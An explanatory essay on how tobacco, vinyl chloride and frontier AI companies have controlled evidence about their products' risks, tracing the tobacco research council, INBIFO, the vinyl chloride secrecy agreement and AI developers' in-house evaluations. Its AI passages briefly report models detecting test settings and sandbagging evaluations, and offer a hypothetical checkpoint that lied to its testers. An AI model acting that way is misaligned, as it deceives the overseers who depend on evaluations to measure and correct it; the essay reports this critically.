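# Industry control of risk evidence in tobacco, chemicals and artificial intelligence

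## What it means for a maker to control the evidence about its product

A maker controls the evidence about its product's risks when it can decide which studies of those risks go ahead, who sees the results and how the public hears of them. Cigarette manufacturers had this power for decades, and so did companies that made chemicals used in plastics and non-stick pans. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, have a similar power today. They run many of the safety tests on their own models and choose how much of the results to publish.

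Tobacco is the usual comparison. In 1953, cigarette executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel to agree on a response to the cancer findings. The next year, manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty while they privately funded research that reinforced the link between smoking and disease. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, recounts this episode and concludes that regulation suffers when an industry knows more about a risk than anyone else and keeps its research closed. The report explicitly does not equate the motives of AI companies with those of the tobacco companies, and it notes that many AI companies have themselves spoken of the need for transparency.

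### Why the maker learns first

A chemical company can order toxicity studies, which give animals or cells measured doses of a substance and record the damage, before anyone outside the company thinks to ask for a sample. Its workers often breathe and touch more of the substance than any customer will, and the company knows who worked in which building, for how long, and perhaps what the plant doctor wrote down. Epidemiologists use records like these to study how disease is distributed across groups of people and what might explain the pattern.

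Outsiders can do epidemiology without the maker's help when they can find out who was exposed. Anyone can ask people whether they smoke, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study that Bommasani and colleagues cite found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. But if a solvent never leaves the factory, an outside researcher cannot count the cancers among the workers who handled it without the employer's list of those workers. The researcher may not even know which solvent it was if the company treats that as a trade secret. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it, and the law protects it as long as the owner takes care to keep it confidential.

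AI developers start with a similar lead. An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as text or code. Most current models learn to do this from data, and what they learn is stored in their weights, the billions of numbers that determine their output. As training adjusts the weights, developers save copies called checkpoints. An early checkpoint may behave quite differently from the version customers get.

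An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. It is an in-house evaluation when the developer designs, runs and reports it. Developers also add safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. A developer can switch these off to test the model without them. Outsiders mostly need the developer's permission to run such a test, except on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

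Many developers publish a system card around the time they release a model, which describes the model, the tests they ran on it and the risks they found. By then their staff may have been working with the model for some time. This internal deployment is AI's closest equivalent to the factory floor, because the first people to see how the product behaves in long use are the company's employees.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists what developers know and outsiders often do not: the training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal evaluations. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. A laboratory with a sample of a solvent can repeat a toxicity study, but retraining a leading AI model from scratch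 would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out that scientists who study social media, search engines and AI depend for their data on the industry that their research might lead governments to regulate.

A developer can still be wrong about its own model. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, and that in experiments some models have performed below their true ability on evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. A solvent's toxicity, by contrast, does not change when someone measures it. So an AI developer knows more about its model than outsiders do, but its knowledge may still fall well short of the facts.

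### Why silence pays

A company that reports a hazard faces immediate disadvantages. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes what discourages AI developers from reporting hazards. (Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer.) A report may reveal commercial secrets, damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, while rivals who keep quiet suffer none of this. Even a well-meaning company cannot remove that competitive disadvantage alone.

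Much of the benefit of disclosure goes to people other than the maker. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an ordinary market failure, in which companies have less reason to spend money preventing harm that is diffuse, slow or hard to trace. Their example is a person whose likeness is used in fake intimate images, a harm that the product's price does not reflect.

Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, a law review article about environmental law, argues that when the stakes are high, companies resist producing information that could incriminate them and also spend money to discredit public research that points to harm. Delay alone can be worth the expense. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) reports two examples that a speaker named Michaels gave at a workshop. In the first, a public relations campaign over fluorocarbons,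 chemicals some of which deplete the ozone layer, delayed regulation for several years, long enough for DuPont to sell a new fluorocarbon product and keep its market share. The campaign achieved this even though it lost the scientific argument and the researchers on the other side won a Nobel Prize. In the second, a consultancy called the Weinberg Group, working for two pharmaceutical companies, delayed a drug's withdrawal by ten years.

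Financial penalties for withholding evidence are unlikely to deter a manager who looks five years ahead, because they can arrive decades later. Under a 1998 settlement with US states and territories, the four largest cigarette companies agreed to payments that Bommasani and colleagues put at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. But the settlement came 44 years after the public statements of 1954, and few of the executives who approved those statements can still have been in charge.

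A company can also avoid the choice by never running the study. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) addresses the same problem in tort law, under which injured people sue for damages. A rule that makes companies disclose what they know doesn't cover what they deliberately avoided learning, so Wagner wants liability rules that also make them investigate.

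Developers sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. Bengio and colleagues accept that a developer may withhold details of its training data to protect intellectual property or keep the model secure, and Kolt and colleagues point out that a malicious reader could exploit a report on a model's dangerous abilities. But a developer can also use these reasons to hide bad practice. If it says nothing about its training data, outsiders cannot tell whether it is guarding an honest advantage or hiding its use of unlicensed work.

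### Four practices

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) sorts the ways companies control risk evidence into four practices. It draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals and applies the scheme to firms that develop general-purpose AI. Two imaginary companies can illustrate the scheme: a plant that makes an industrial solvent and a developer about to release a new AI model.

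Information generation is influence over what research happens and how. The plant's managers pay for a 90-day study in rats and turn down their toxicologist's request for a two-year one, so a tumour that takes eighteen months to grow will never appear in the results. The AI developer gives its model a multiple-choice test on dangerous biology and skips a slower trial in which novices would attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help. In both cases the choice of test largely determines the answer, even though nobody has falsified anything. Bengio and colleagues cite a real experiment in which language models given extra training to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. A developer that ran only standard benchmarks would have missed this, because the warm models scored about as well on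 them as more reliable models did.

Once a result exists, somebody decides who may see it. Ezell and Bucknall call this information visibility, and the term covers people inside the company as well as outside it. Suppose the plant doctor finds liver damage in eleven workers from one building. The company's lawyers take over the file, and neither the safety committee nor the workers ever hear about the finding. Or suppose an evaluation team at the AI developer discovers that an early checkpoint lied to its testers about what it had done, and the finding stays on a restricted page. The third-party evaluators who arrive a month later get the finished model with its safeguards on, and nobody tells them what the team found.

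A company cannot hide what a university has already published, but it can affect how many people believe it. Ezell and Bucknall call this perceived information credibility. The plant pays a consultant to write a letter to a journal arguing that a university's study of solvent workers is too small to trust, and the letter does not mention the fee. This is an example of funded doubt, which is research or publicity that an industry pays for to make a known or likely harm look uncertain. A company can also make evidence seem more credible than it is. The AI developer states in its system card that independent experts tested the model, but leaves out that they had three days and that the company picked the tests.

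In the last of the four, information acknowledgment, people in the company may have all the facts and still avoid the conclusion. This matters because legal duties and voluntary promises often take effect only once a company recognises a risk. Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, requires a company to notify the government immediately when it learns that its chemical may pose a substantial risk. So the plant's managers record the liver cases as unexplained and in need of further study, and do the same the next year. The AI developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that crosses a certain danger threshold. When its new model scores right at the threshold, management calls the result inconclusive and releases the model on schedule.

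The practices overlap. A contract that forbids staff to discuss a hazard restricts the visibility of evidence, and if researchers then avoid the subject, it also restricts the generation of evidence. The scheme also doesn't show why a company acted as it did. Ezell and Bucknall write that firms "may have incentives to preclude, conceal, or distort" information about risks, but an incentive doesn't prove that anybody acted on it. An honest manager could have made some of the choices in these examples, since two-year rat studies are expensive and borderline test results are sometimes inconclusive, but the consultant's unpaid-looking letter is harder to excuse.

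Ezell and Bucknall propose seven groups of policy remedies: better scientific oversight, changes to liability and immunity rules, risk assessment by outsiders, limits on confidentiality protections, protection for whistleblowers and others who report risks, wider legal privileges, and compulsory experiments. Some of these may conflict. For instance, a privilege that kept a company's investigation of itself out of court might lead to more tests but let fewer people see the results.

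The four practices also make it possible to compare a cigarette company with an AI developer without assuming that the two are alike. The cigarette companies' laboratories and research council mainly concern generation and credibility. The secrecy agreement among vinyl chloride manufacturers concerns visibility, as do trade secrecy claims under chemical law and the nondisclosure agreements of AI companies. The DuPont and 3M cases also involve acknowledgment, because a company's duty to report depends on what it has recognised as a risk. Makers of patented seeds and closed AI models can limit the generation of evidence by others, because they control access to the products that others would need to study. AI developers' evaluations of their own models involve all four practices.

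The record is much better for tobacco than for AI. Litigation forced the tobacco companies to share evidence they had held for years, including papers that show what they knew while they were denying it. AI companies do a large share of the safety research on their products themselves and, as AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* argues, have become less and less open about what they find.

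## The cigarette companies' laboratories and research council, 1953 to 1998

In 1953, experimenters reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused cancer when painted on the skin of mice. The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey had described an association between smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed it in 1950. But smokers differ from non-smokers in other ways too, so sceptics could attribute the cancer to one of those differences. The mouse experiment avoided this objection because the experimenters chose which mice to expose to the tar.

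The companies' chief executives responded by meeting at the Plaza Hotel, and they took advice from John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, he persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, since research could also create doubt. In January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in American newspapers. In it they described their interest in people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

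In public, the companies said the committee would pay for independent research into whether smoking caused lung cancer. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Bero concludes from internal papers of the manufacturer Brown & Williamson that the committee's real purpose was public relations. The companies wanted people to believe that nobody had proved the hazards of smoking.

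In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (Kessler 2006), the judgment in the US government's racketeering case against the cigarette companies, Judge Gladys Kessler found that scientists had reached no consensus on smoking and disease before the Surgeon General's report of 1964, so the companies could truthfully say in 1954 that scientists disagreed. But she also found that the companies acknowledged a link between smoking and disease in internal documents while jointly denying it in public.

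### How the council chose its research

The council had a Scientific Advisory Board of well-respected researchers, who reviewed funding applications much as a government agency or a large foundation would. But the council awarded some money without the board's review. Bero reports that from 1966 industry lawyers took direct responsibility for many of the council's funding decisions, and that between 1972 and 1991 the council awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects". Lawyers helped choose these projects, design the research and spread the results.

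In its proposed findings, the US Department of Justice (2003) described how each manufacturer approved its lawyers' recommendations. This was one party's case, but Judge Kessler also placed the special projects under research "Directed by Defendants' Executives and Lawyers", along with several "Lawyers' Special Accounts" that existed alongside them.

In April 1978 Ernest Pepples, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote to the company's chairman about the uses of the council. He wrote that it had begun as a public relations effort, that its research also met a legal responsibility, and that the industry needed research that would let it respond quickly to anti-smoking groups. He added that the special projects helped find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry in court or before legislators. Addison Yeaman, an earlier general counsel of the company, called the council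 the "best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy", according to the SourceWatch wiki page *Council for Tobacco Research*.

In December 1970, Helmut Wakeham, a scientist and vice-president at Philip Morris, wrote a memo about the best programme for the council. He admitted that the industry wanted evidence that "denies the allegation that cigaret smoking causes disease", but thought such evidence would be difficult or impossible to find. The council could instead study other causes of the diseases that smokers get, but he thought this was unlikely to help much. It could also supply expert witnesses, but their ties to the industry might soon discredit them. He preferred research on smoking itself that the industry could use directly.

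Research on other causes continued anyway, with two law firms that had tobacco clients, Covington & Burling and Jacob & Medinger, paying for studies of stress, low-protein diets and genetic factors in lung disease. Such work can be sound. Stress may well harm the lungs, and a good study of smoking should allow for it. But a defence lawyer who can show a jury several other possible causes of a plaintiff's illness doesn't have to show that cigarettes are safe.

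The companies used a similar arrangement for second-hand smoke. In 1988 Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which again had two kinds of grant. From 1989 to 1993 it awarded $11.2 million to projects reviewed by a scientific board and $4.0 million to projects approved by its directors, who were tobacco executives. According to Bero, 70% of the board-reviewed projects examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of the projects the executives approved examined second-hand smoke. Most of the executives' projects measured people's exposure to smoke rather than its health effects. Industry witnesses cited such work at hearings on smoking restrictions. One study the center funded supported testimony that good ventilation made such restrictions unnecessary, until a congressional subcommittee found that its data had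 been altered and fabricated.

### Reynolds closes its animal laboratory

Some companies also ran their own biological experiments. At R.J. Reynolds in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, scientists exposed mice, rats and rabbits to cigarette smoke. In March 1970 the company abruptly ordered 26 members of its biological research division to hand their notebooks to the legal department, and then fired them. The firings became known as the "mouse house massacre", after the building where the experiments took place. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says Reynolds Feared Test Results* (1996) reports that one of the 26, Joseph Bumgarner, described the events in a deposition for a Texas lawsuit. He testified that lawyers and executives had disbanded a major project on smoking and emphysema because they feared that opponents could use its findings in court.

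Bumgarner was a dismissed employee describing his employer's motives a quarter of a century later, but a document from the time supports part of his account. Weissbecker (1969), in a confidential memo titled *R.J. Reynolds Biological Research Program*, describes a conversation with a Reynolds scientist at a Council for Tobacco Research meeting that December. The scientist said that rats at Reynolds had received the smoke of up to 500 cigarettes and had developed emphysema. The researchers were looking for other changes, apparently without success. Weissbecker sent a copy of the memo to Thomas Osdene of Philip Morris, so a competitor knew about the rats three months before Reynolds closed the laboratory and 26 years before newspapers reported the closure.

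Lawyers continued to control research at Reynolds after that. A 104-page internal memo from 1985 covers 30 years in which health research came second to legal and regulatory concerns. A congressional committee later released it with some 39,000 other documents. The Los Angeles Times' *RJR Lawyers Quashed Research, Memo Says* reports that lawyers restricted what company scientists could study and publish, and how they communicated their findings. They also suppressed one scientist's method for removing carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke. Reynolds could presumably have sold a cigarette with less carbon monoxide, but advertising it would have meant admitting that the gas was a problem in other cigarettes.

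Anyone could buy cigarettes, so closing a company laboratory did not stop outsiders from testing them. In February 1970, a month before the dismissals, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that 12 of 86 dogs taught to smoke had developed lung cancer. The American Cancer Society had funded the study. *Mother Jones* recounts that the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, first appealed to animal lovers and then claimed that the result had no bearing on human smokers.

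### Philip Morris's laboratory in Cologne

Philip Morris was meanwhile setting up a laboratory like the one Reynolds was about to close. Wakeham had argued since 1968 that the company needed its own biological data. In a 1969 business case he wrote, "We must know more about our products than anyone else", so that competitors and opponents could not surprise the company. Joseph Cullman, the chief executive, had serious reservations about doing the work in-house in the United States. He was more willing to accept contract research in Europe, which he thought carried little risk of unattractive repercussions at home.

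In 1970 the Institut für Industrielle und Biologische Forschung (INBIFO), a laboratory in Cologne, came up for sale. Wakeham recommended it as a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". Philip Morris bought it through a Swiss subsidiary to make the connection less visible. It then hired Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish university professor, as coordinator. Bero writes that Rylander passed INBIFO's findings to executives in the United States, who decided whether to publish them or keep them secret. From the 1980s Philip Morris paid him $150,000 a year in fees and other compensation, according to *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*.

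The executives tried to keep INBIFO's work out of the company's American files. In 1977 one of them reprimanded a researcher in Switzerland for suggesting that samples go straight to Cologne. He wrote that the company had "gone to great pains to eliminate any written contact with INBIFO", and that they might consider a dummy mailing address in Cologne if the researcher disliked sending samples through the Swiss office. He then asked for every copy of the researcher's letter. A handwritten note that court papers attribute to Osdene, Rylander's contact at Philip Morris, allowed telephone calls and telexes, which would be destroyed. Important letters were to go to the writer's home, where he would act on them and destroy them.

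Much of INBIFO's work concerned sidestream smoke, which drifts from the lit end of a cigarette and makes up much of the smoke a non-smoker breathes. In a 1982 experiment, INBIFO's scientists exposed rats for 21 days to either sidestream smoke or mainstream smoke, which the smoker draws in. All the rats were exhausted at the end of each day's exposure. The mainstream group recovered by the next morning, but the sidestream group still had shaggy fur and breathed with whistling and rattling sounds. The scientists estimated that mainstream smoke would have to be about three times as concentrated to produce reactions as strong.

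Schick and Glantz (2005), in *Philip Morris toxicological experiments with fresh sidestream smoke*, combined INBIFO's unpublished results and found that inhaled sidestream smoke was about four times as toxic as mainstream smoke per gram of particles. When the laboratory applied condensed smoke to animals' skin, the sidestream condensate caused two to six times as many tumours per gram. Three weeks of exposure to only 2 micrograms of particles per litre of air could damage the lining of the animals' airways. From these results, Schick and Glantz calculated that acute effects in people would be unlikely at 2 micrograms per cubic metre, which is a thousandth of the concentration that injured the animals and far below the level in ordinary smoky rooms.

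INBIFO's scientists wrote more than 800 reports on sidestream smoke between 1981 and 1989. They do not appear to have published a paper on the subject until 1994, and that paper left out the important findings on the smoke's dangers. They also published a study that suggested a link between lung cancer and green tea. During these years Philip Morris maintained that it did no biological work on smoking. One of its senior scientists summarised the position in 1980 as "We within the industry are ignorant of any relationship between smoking and disease."

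A University of Geneva committee concluded in 2004 that Rylander, who also held a post at the university, could not be considered independent of the tobacco industry. He had already sued two Swiss public health advocates for libel over their statements about his industry ties, and a Geneva court found that the statements were true.

### How lawyers shielded the science

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, which is called discovery. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications between a lawyer and a client about legal advice, so that people can be frank with their lawyers. A company cannot make a laboratory result privileged just by giving a lawyer a copy. But if a lawyer commissions the experiment and receives the report, the company can argue that the report is part of the legal advice, and a plaintiff who has never seen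 it will struggle to prove otherwise.

Brown & Williamson's lawyers worked out ways to screen scientific reports from affiliated companies abroad so that privilege would cover them, but they could not be sure that it would. In February 1986 the company's counsel, J. K. Wells, advised that its parent, British American Tobacco, could keep useful evidence from plaintiffs only by getting good legal advice and ceasing to produce helpful information "in Canada, Germany, Brazil and other places". He was proposing to control what evidence was produced because the company might not be able to control who saw it. Philip Morris had the same worry about its Cologne laboratory, INBIFO. In 1990 its law firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, advised that INBIFO's files would not be immune from discovery in American courts, though the firm took some comfort from the fact that most of the records were on computers and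 in German.

A law firm's involvement could also hide who had done the research. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential Japanese study that linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer. The industry objected that some women who said they had never smoked actually had. If smokers' wives were especially likely to have smoked in secret, the study would wrongly attribute cancers caused by their own smoking to their husbands'. This error is called misclassification bias, and it is reasonable to check for it. The companies paid for a study to do so, with Japanese investigators as its public representatives and the law firm Covington & Burling managing the project behind the scenes.

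When the results appeared in 1995, the only named author was an industry consultant. The paper acknowledged money from "several companies of the tobacco industry" but didn't mention the law firm's role or that of the company scientist who had supervised the work. One of the Japanese investigators, E. Yano, had not known that the paper existed. But he had kept the original data, and in 2005 he reported that the published analysis left out data that did not support the industry's objection. According to Bero, the full data changed the conclusion.

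### Who wrote that passive smoking was harmless

Policymakers often rely on review articles, which summarise many studies. In the 1990s, reviews of passive smoking disagreed sharply about whether it did any harm. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero tried to explain why in a 1998 paper for the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They searched two medical databases and a collection of conference proceedings and found 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. Three-quarters of these did not disclose who had paid for them, according to the British Medical Journal's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. Barnes and Bero recorded each review's conclusion, quality, topic and year, whether it had been peer reviewed, and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

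Thirty-nine of the 106 reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with industry ties had written 29 of those.

| Authors | Found no harm | Found harm | Share finding no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| Without such ties | 10 | 65 | 13% |

Barnes and Bero then used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. Only industry affiliation predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it does not. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5, for authors with industry ties and 10 to 65, or about 0.15, for everyone else. The ratio between these odds is roughly 94, and adjusting for the other factors lowers it to 88.4.

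The *British Medical Journal*'s news item described an industry-affiliated review as "88 times more likely" to find no harm, which confuses odds with probability. Of the affiliated reviews, 94% found no harm, about seven times the 13% among the other reviews. The odds ratio of 88 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 477, because only two of the affiliated reviews found harm. But even the lower bound is a very large effect.

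The paper doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, since the companies may have hired people who already doubted the danger. Either way, the effect on a legislator reading many reviews would have been much the same. A careful reader couldn't have relied on the usual signs of a bad paper, because neither quality scores nor peer review predicted a review's conclusion.

### How the record came out

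Smokers began suing cigarette manufacturers around 1954. The lawsuits had achieved little when the Surgeon General's report appeared ten years later. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, they took another 30 years to begin having a deep impact on tobacco control. The companies made cases needlessly expensive for plaintiffs, so very few people made ill by cigarettes sued on their own.

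By the mid-1990s, insiders such as Merrell Williams, Jeffrey Wigand and Victor DeNoble had disclosed documents and given testimony. The largest release came from a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield. A state seeking to recover medical costs could afford a long case that a sick smoker could not. Under the 1998 settlement, six leading tobacco companies had to open millions of pages of internal records to the public, in depositories in Minnesota and Guildford, England.

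Later that year the manufacturers reached the Master Settlement Agreement with the attorneys general of 46 states. It required most of them, but not British American Tobacco or the Liggett Group, to put their documents on public websites, together with those of the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute. The states had wanted more regulation, but a broader deal from 1997, which would have given the Food and Drug Administration wide powers over tobacco, needed an act of Congress and failed. Congress did not grant the agency such powers until 2009.

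The federal government brought its own case against the companies under the racketeering law, which Congress had written to fight organised crime. Judge Kessler heard 84 witnesses and took a year to write a 1,652-page opinion, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Philip Morris uses chemical industry consultants to perpetuate light cigarette myth*. In August 2006 she ruled that the companies had devised and carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas the government alleged. An appeals court upheld her finding of liability in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

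In 2004 the judge found that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers had violated her order to preserve documents. According to the US Department of Justice, she barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, or $250,000 for each of them. The public archives are also incomplete, because companies could black out passages that they claimed were privileged or contained trade secrets. Researchers who studied British American Tobacco's lobbying in Europe found that the company had redacted every document whose title indicated that it would describe one of its main proposals in detail.

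The surviving documents are still far more than anyone can read. The Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco, which now also holds papers from other industries, contains about 150 million pages. Akselrad and Proctor (2026) describe INDRA, an AI tool for searching the library alongside other collections, including ToxicDocs, which Columbia University and the City University of New York run. INDRA uses Claude, a language model from the AI developer Anthropic. A researcher first picks a set of documents, and the model is allowed to retrieve only those. The tool labels any claim that draws on the model's general training or on interpretation, and a separate program that doesn't use AI checks each quotation against the scanned text.

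In its developers' own preliminary tests, INDRA fabricated less with these safeguards than the ordinary version of the model did. But checking quotations cannot show whether a memo was honest. Akselrad and Proctor warn that company staff wrote some of these papers with a future lawsuit in mind, so a historian, with or without a model, cannot always take them at face value.

The Minnesota depositories gave the public access to company documents 44 years after the first suits. INBIFO's 1982 rat experiment stayed out of the public record for about 16 years, and Schick and Glantz published their analysis of the laboratory's sidestream research seven years after that. Hirayama's study of second-hand smoke appeared in 1981, and in 1986 the Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded, without INBIFO's results, that second-hand smoke causes disease.

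But they had to rely heavily on epidemiology, and the effects epidemiologists found were small enough to dispute. A large European study put the increase in lung cancer risk for non-smokers married to smokers at 16%. In the 1990s Philip Morris lobbied for rules under which officials would ignore any exposure that less than doubled a risk, which would have excluded that result. Animal experiments do not depend on what people say about their smoking habits, but the open literature contained little animal research on fresh sidestream smoke, which Philip Morris had been studying in this way since the early 1980s.

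## The vinyl chloride secrecy agreement, 1972 to 1974

Vinyl chloride is a gas that chemical companies turn into polyvinyl chloride (PVC), the plastic in many pipes, floor coverings, window frames and cables. Inside a closed reactor, the gas molecules join into long chains and form a solid resin, a process called polymerisation. By 1971 the world made about 7 million tonnes of vinyl chloride a year. *Vinyl chloride carcinogenesis* (Duck, 1975) ranked it second only to ethylene among the raw materials for plastics. Until the mid-1970s companies also sold it as a propellant for aerosol cans, including hairspray.

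Workers in polymerisation plants breathed vinyl chloride gas, and those who cleaned the reactors had the worst exposure. They went down into tanks ten feet deep and chipped hardened residue off the walls. From 1954 the US limit for vinyl chloride in workplace air was 500 parts per million (ppm). The Manufacturing Chemists Association (MCA), the industry's trade association, had in effect chosen the figure. A consultant to the manufacturer Union Carbide later noted that it was based on a single guinea pig study from the 1930s.

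*Vinyl chloride*, a chapter by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, describes what the companies learned next. It relies heavily on *Deceit and Denial*, a 2002 book by the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner. In 1959 V. K. Rowe, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, wrote to the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich that exposure at the limit would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers. By 1961 Dow's toxicologists were recommending an exposure limit of 50 ppm, but the existing limit did not change.

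In the 1960s doctors found that some PVC workers were losing bone from their fingers, a painful disease called acroosteolysis. The MCA paid University of Michigan researchers to study it, and in 1969 they advised plants to ventilate until the air held less than 50 ppm of vinyl chloride. An MCA committee voted seven to three against accepting the report. It then voted unanimously to accept a version that called the cause of the disease unknown.

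### Maltoni's experiments

The first evidence that vinyl chloride could cause cancer came by accident. The Belgian company Solvay asked P. L. Viola, the doctor at its Italian factory, to study the bone disease in rats. From 1967 he exposed them to 30,000 ppm of the gas for four hours a day, five days a week. He failed to reproduce the disease, but after ten months 70% of the rats had malignant tumours of the skin and lungs. Viola reported this at a cancer congress in Houston in May 1970. His dose was 60 times the US workplace limit, so manufacturers could reasonably ask whether the gas would cause cancer at the levels workers breathed.

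Cesare Maltoni, who directed a cancer institute in Bologna, began a much larger project in July 1971 to find out. The Italian producer Montedison supported it, and Solvay, Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and a French company joined later. Public institutions also paid a large part of the cost, which came to more than $2 million over ten years.

Maltoni worked in a castle at Bentivoglio, outside Bologna. In one series of experiments, groups of rats, mice and hamsters breathed vinyl chloride at 50, 250, 500, 2,500, 6,000 or 10,000 ppm for twelve months. His team waited until the animals died naturally before examining their organs, so that tumours that took a long time to grow were also counted. The whole project used more than 7,000 animals.

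All three species developed angiosarcoma of the liver, a rare cancer of the blood vessels that affected only about two dozen Americans a year. By late 1972 Maltoni had seen liver and kidney cancers in animals that had breathed 250 ppm, half the legal limit in American factories.

### The promise of secrecy

The US manufacturers were planning their own research and sharing the cost. In *Vinyl Chloride Study* (Harris, 1971), a toxicologist at the tyre and chemical company Uniroyal put his firm's contribution at $4,900 and expected it to fall if foreign producers joined. The Americans then delayed their animal study so that they could use the European results. They could see those results only if they agreed to keep them secret, so Dow and other US companies signed a secrecy agreement in 1972, and ICI collected the signed copies.

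On 14 November 1972 the European and American companies met at the MCA's headquarters in Washington. D. M. Elliott of ICI refused to discuss the European work until everyone had cleared the note paper from the tables. The companies did not doubt the evidence, according to Soffritti and colleagues, but the agreement barred them from disclosing it.

Eleven weeks later, on 30 January 1973, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) published a request for information on 23 workplace hazards, including vinyl chloride. NIOSH is the federal agency that studies such hazards and recommends exposure limits. Soffritti and colleagues say that companies had to comply, while the NIOSH report *Worker Exposure to Vinyl Chloride in Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride Production* (Jones, 1977) describes it only as a request. Either way, the government had asked for information that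 the companies had promised one another to withhold.

Internal papers from that March, quoted in PBS's *The Program*, show that the companies were worried about liability. One document warned that a company selling vinyl chloride as an aerosol propellant had "essentially unlimited liability to the entire U.S. population". Allied Chemical considered leaving that market because it was worth little and the potential liability was great. A confidential Dow memo about the secrecy agreement called for data "to refute, or to explain the European data". A scientist who doubted the data might write the same thing, but the memo also recommended letting the government help design the tests because that would "commit them to the results".

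On 26 March the MCA wrote to its contacts at the companies and treated a failure to reply as consent. It received two replies, one in favour and one against. When company representatives later discussed whether to brief NIOSH, they noted that this letter could look like "evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry" if nobody told the public or at least the government about the results.

### What the trade association told NIOSH

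The briefing took place on 17 July 1973. Scientists from Dow, Union Carbide and Ethyl Corporation attended for the MCA, and David Duffield of ICI represented the European companies. Soffritti and colleagues, citing Markowitz and Rosner, write that the industry mentioned Viola's tumours at 30,000 ppm but not Maltoni's at 250 ppm.

The association's confidential notes contradict this. Best (1973) wrote in *Vinyl Chloride Research Program* that Duffield said the European experiments had produced some tumours. When Donald Lassiter of NIOSH asked about the doses, Duffield named 250 ppm as the lowest at which tumours had appeared. The MCA had an interest in recording that it had been open, but Best was writing privately to the companies, which needed to know what NIOSH had heard. Jones confirms that the MCA told NIOSH about tumours in the European study, though he doesn't give the dose. So the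 secrecy agreement seems to have kept the finding from the US government for eight months, and NIOSH then heard an incomplete and reassuring version.

Duffield told the officials that nobody had yet drawn firm conclusions and that the results would appear in late 1974. He said that an exhaustive examination of ICI's employees had found no hazard, and that there was no reason so far to suspect a threat to human health. Best's notes do not mention liver cancer. This omission may have mattered more than the dose, because angiosarcoma is so rare that a few death certificates from one factory could have been a warning.

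Best also recorded that Keith Jacobson of NIOSH said he had been puzzled by a call about someone who could not buy vinyl chloride for use as an aerosol propellant. Rowe replied that Dow no longer sold it for that purpose, and the scientist from Ethyl said the same of his company. Best did not record why the companies had stopped.

NIOSH did not treat the news as urgent, although the legal limit was twice the dose Duffield had named. Its director called the meeting highly useful and asked for progress reports. Maltoni had presented early results at a symposium in Bologna that April, but regulators do not appear to have noticed. The agreement was therefore only part of the reason the government was slow to act.

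### Why the secret held, and what broke it

A company that broke the agreement risked losing access to Bentivoglio's later results, and it would have gained little over its competitors, since they all sold the same gas. Mary Graham points out in *Reducing toxic risks*, her review of *Deceit and Denial* in Issues in Science and Technology, that companies' interests often diverge, as when makers of unleaded petrol drew attention to the possible health effects of leaded petrol. But no signatory of the vinyl chloride agreement could profit in this way from bad news about the gas. The agreement bound competitors to one another, unlike an AI company's nondisclosure agreement, which typically binds an employee to an employer.

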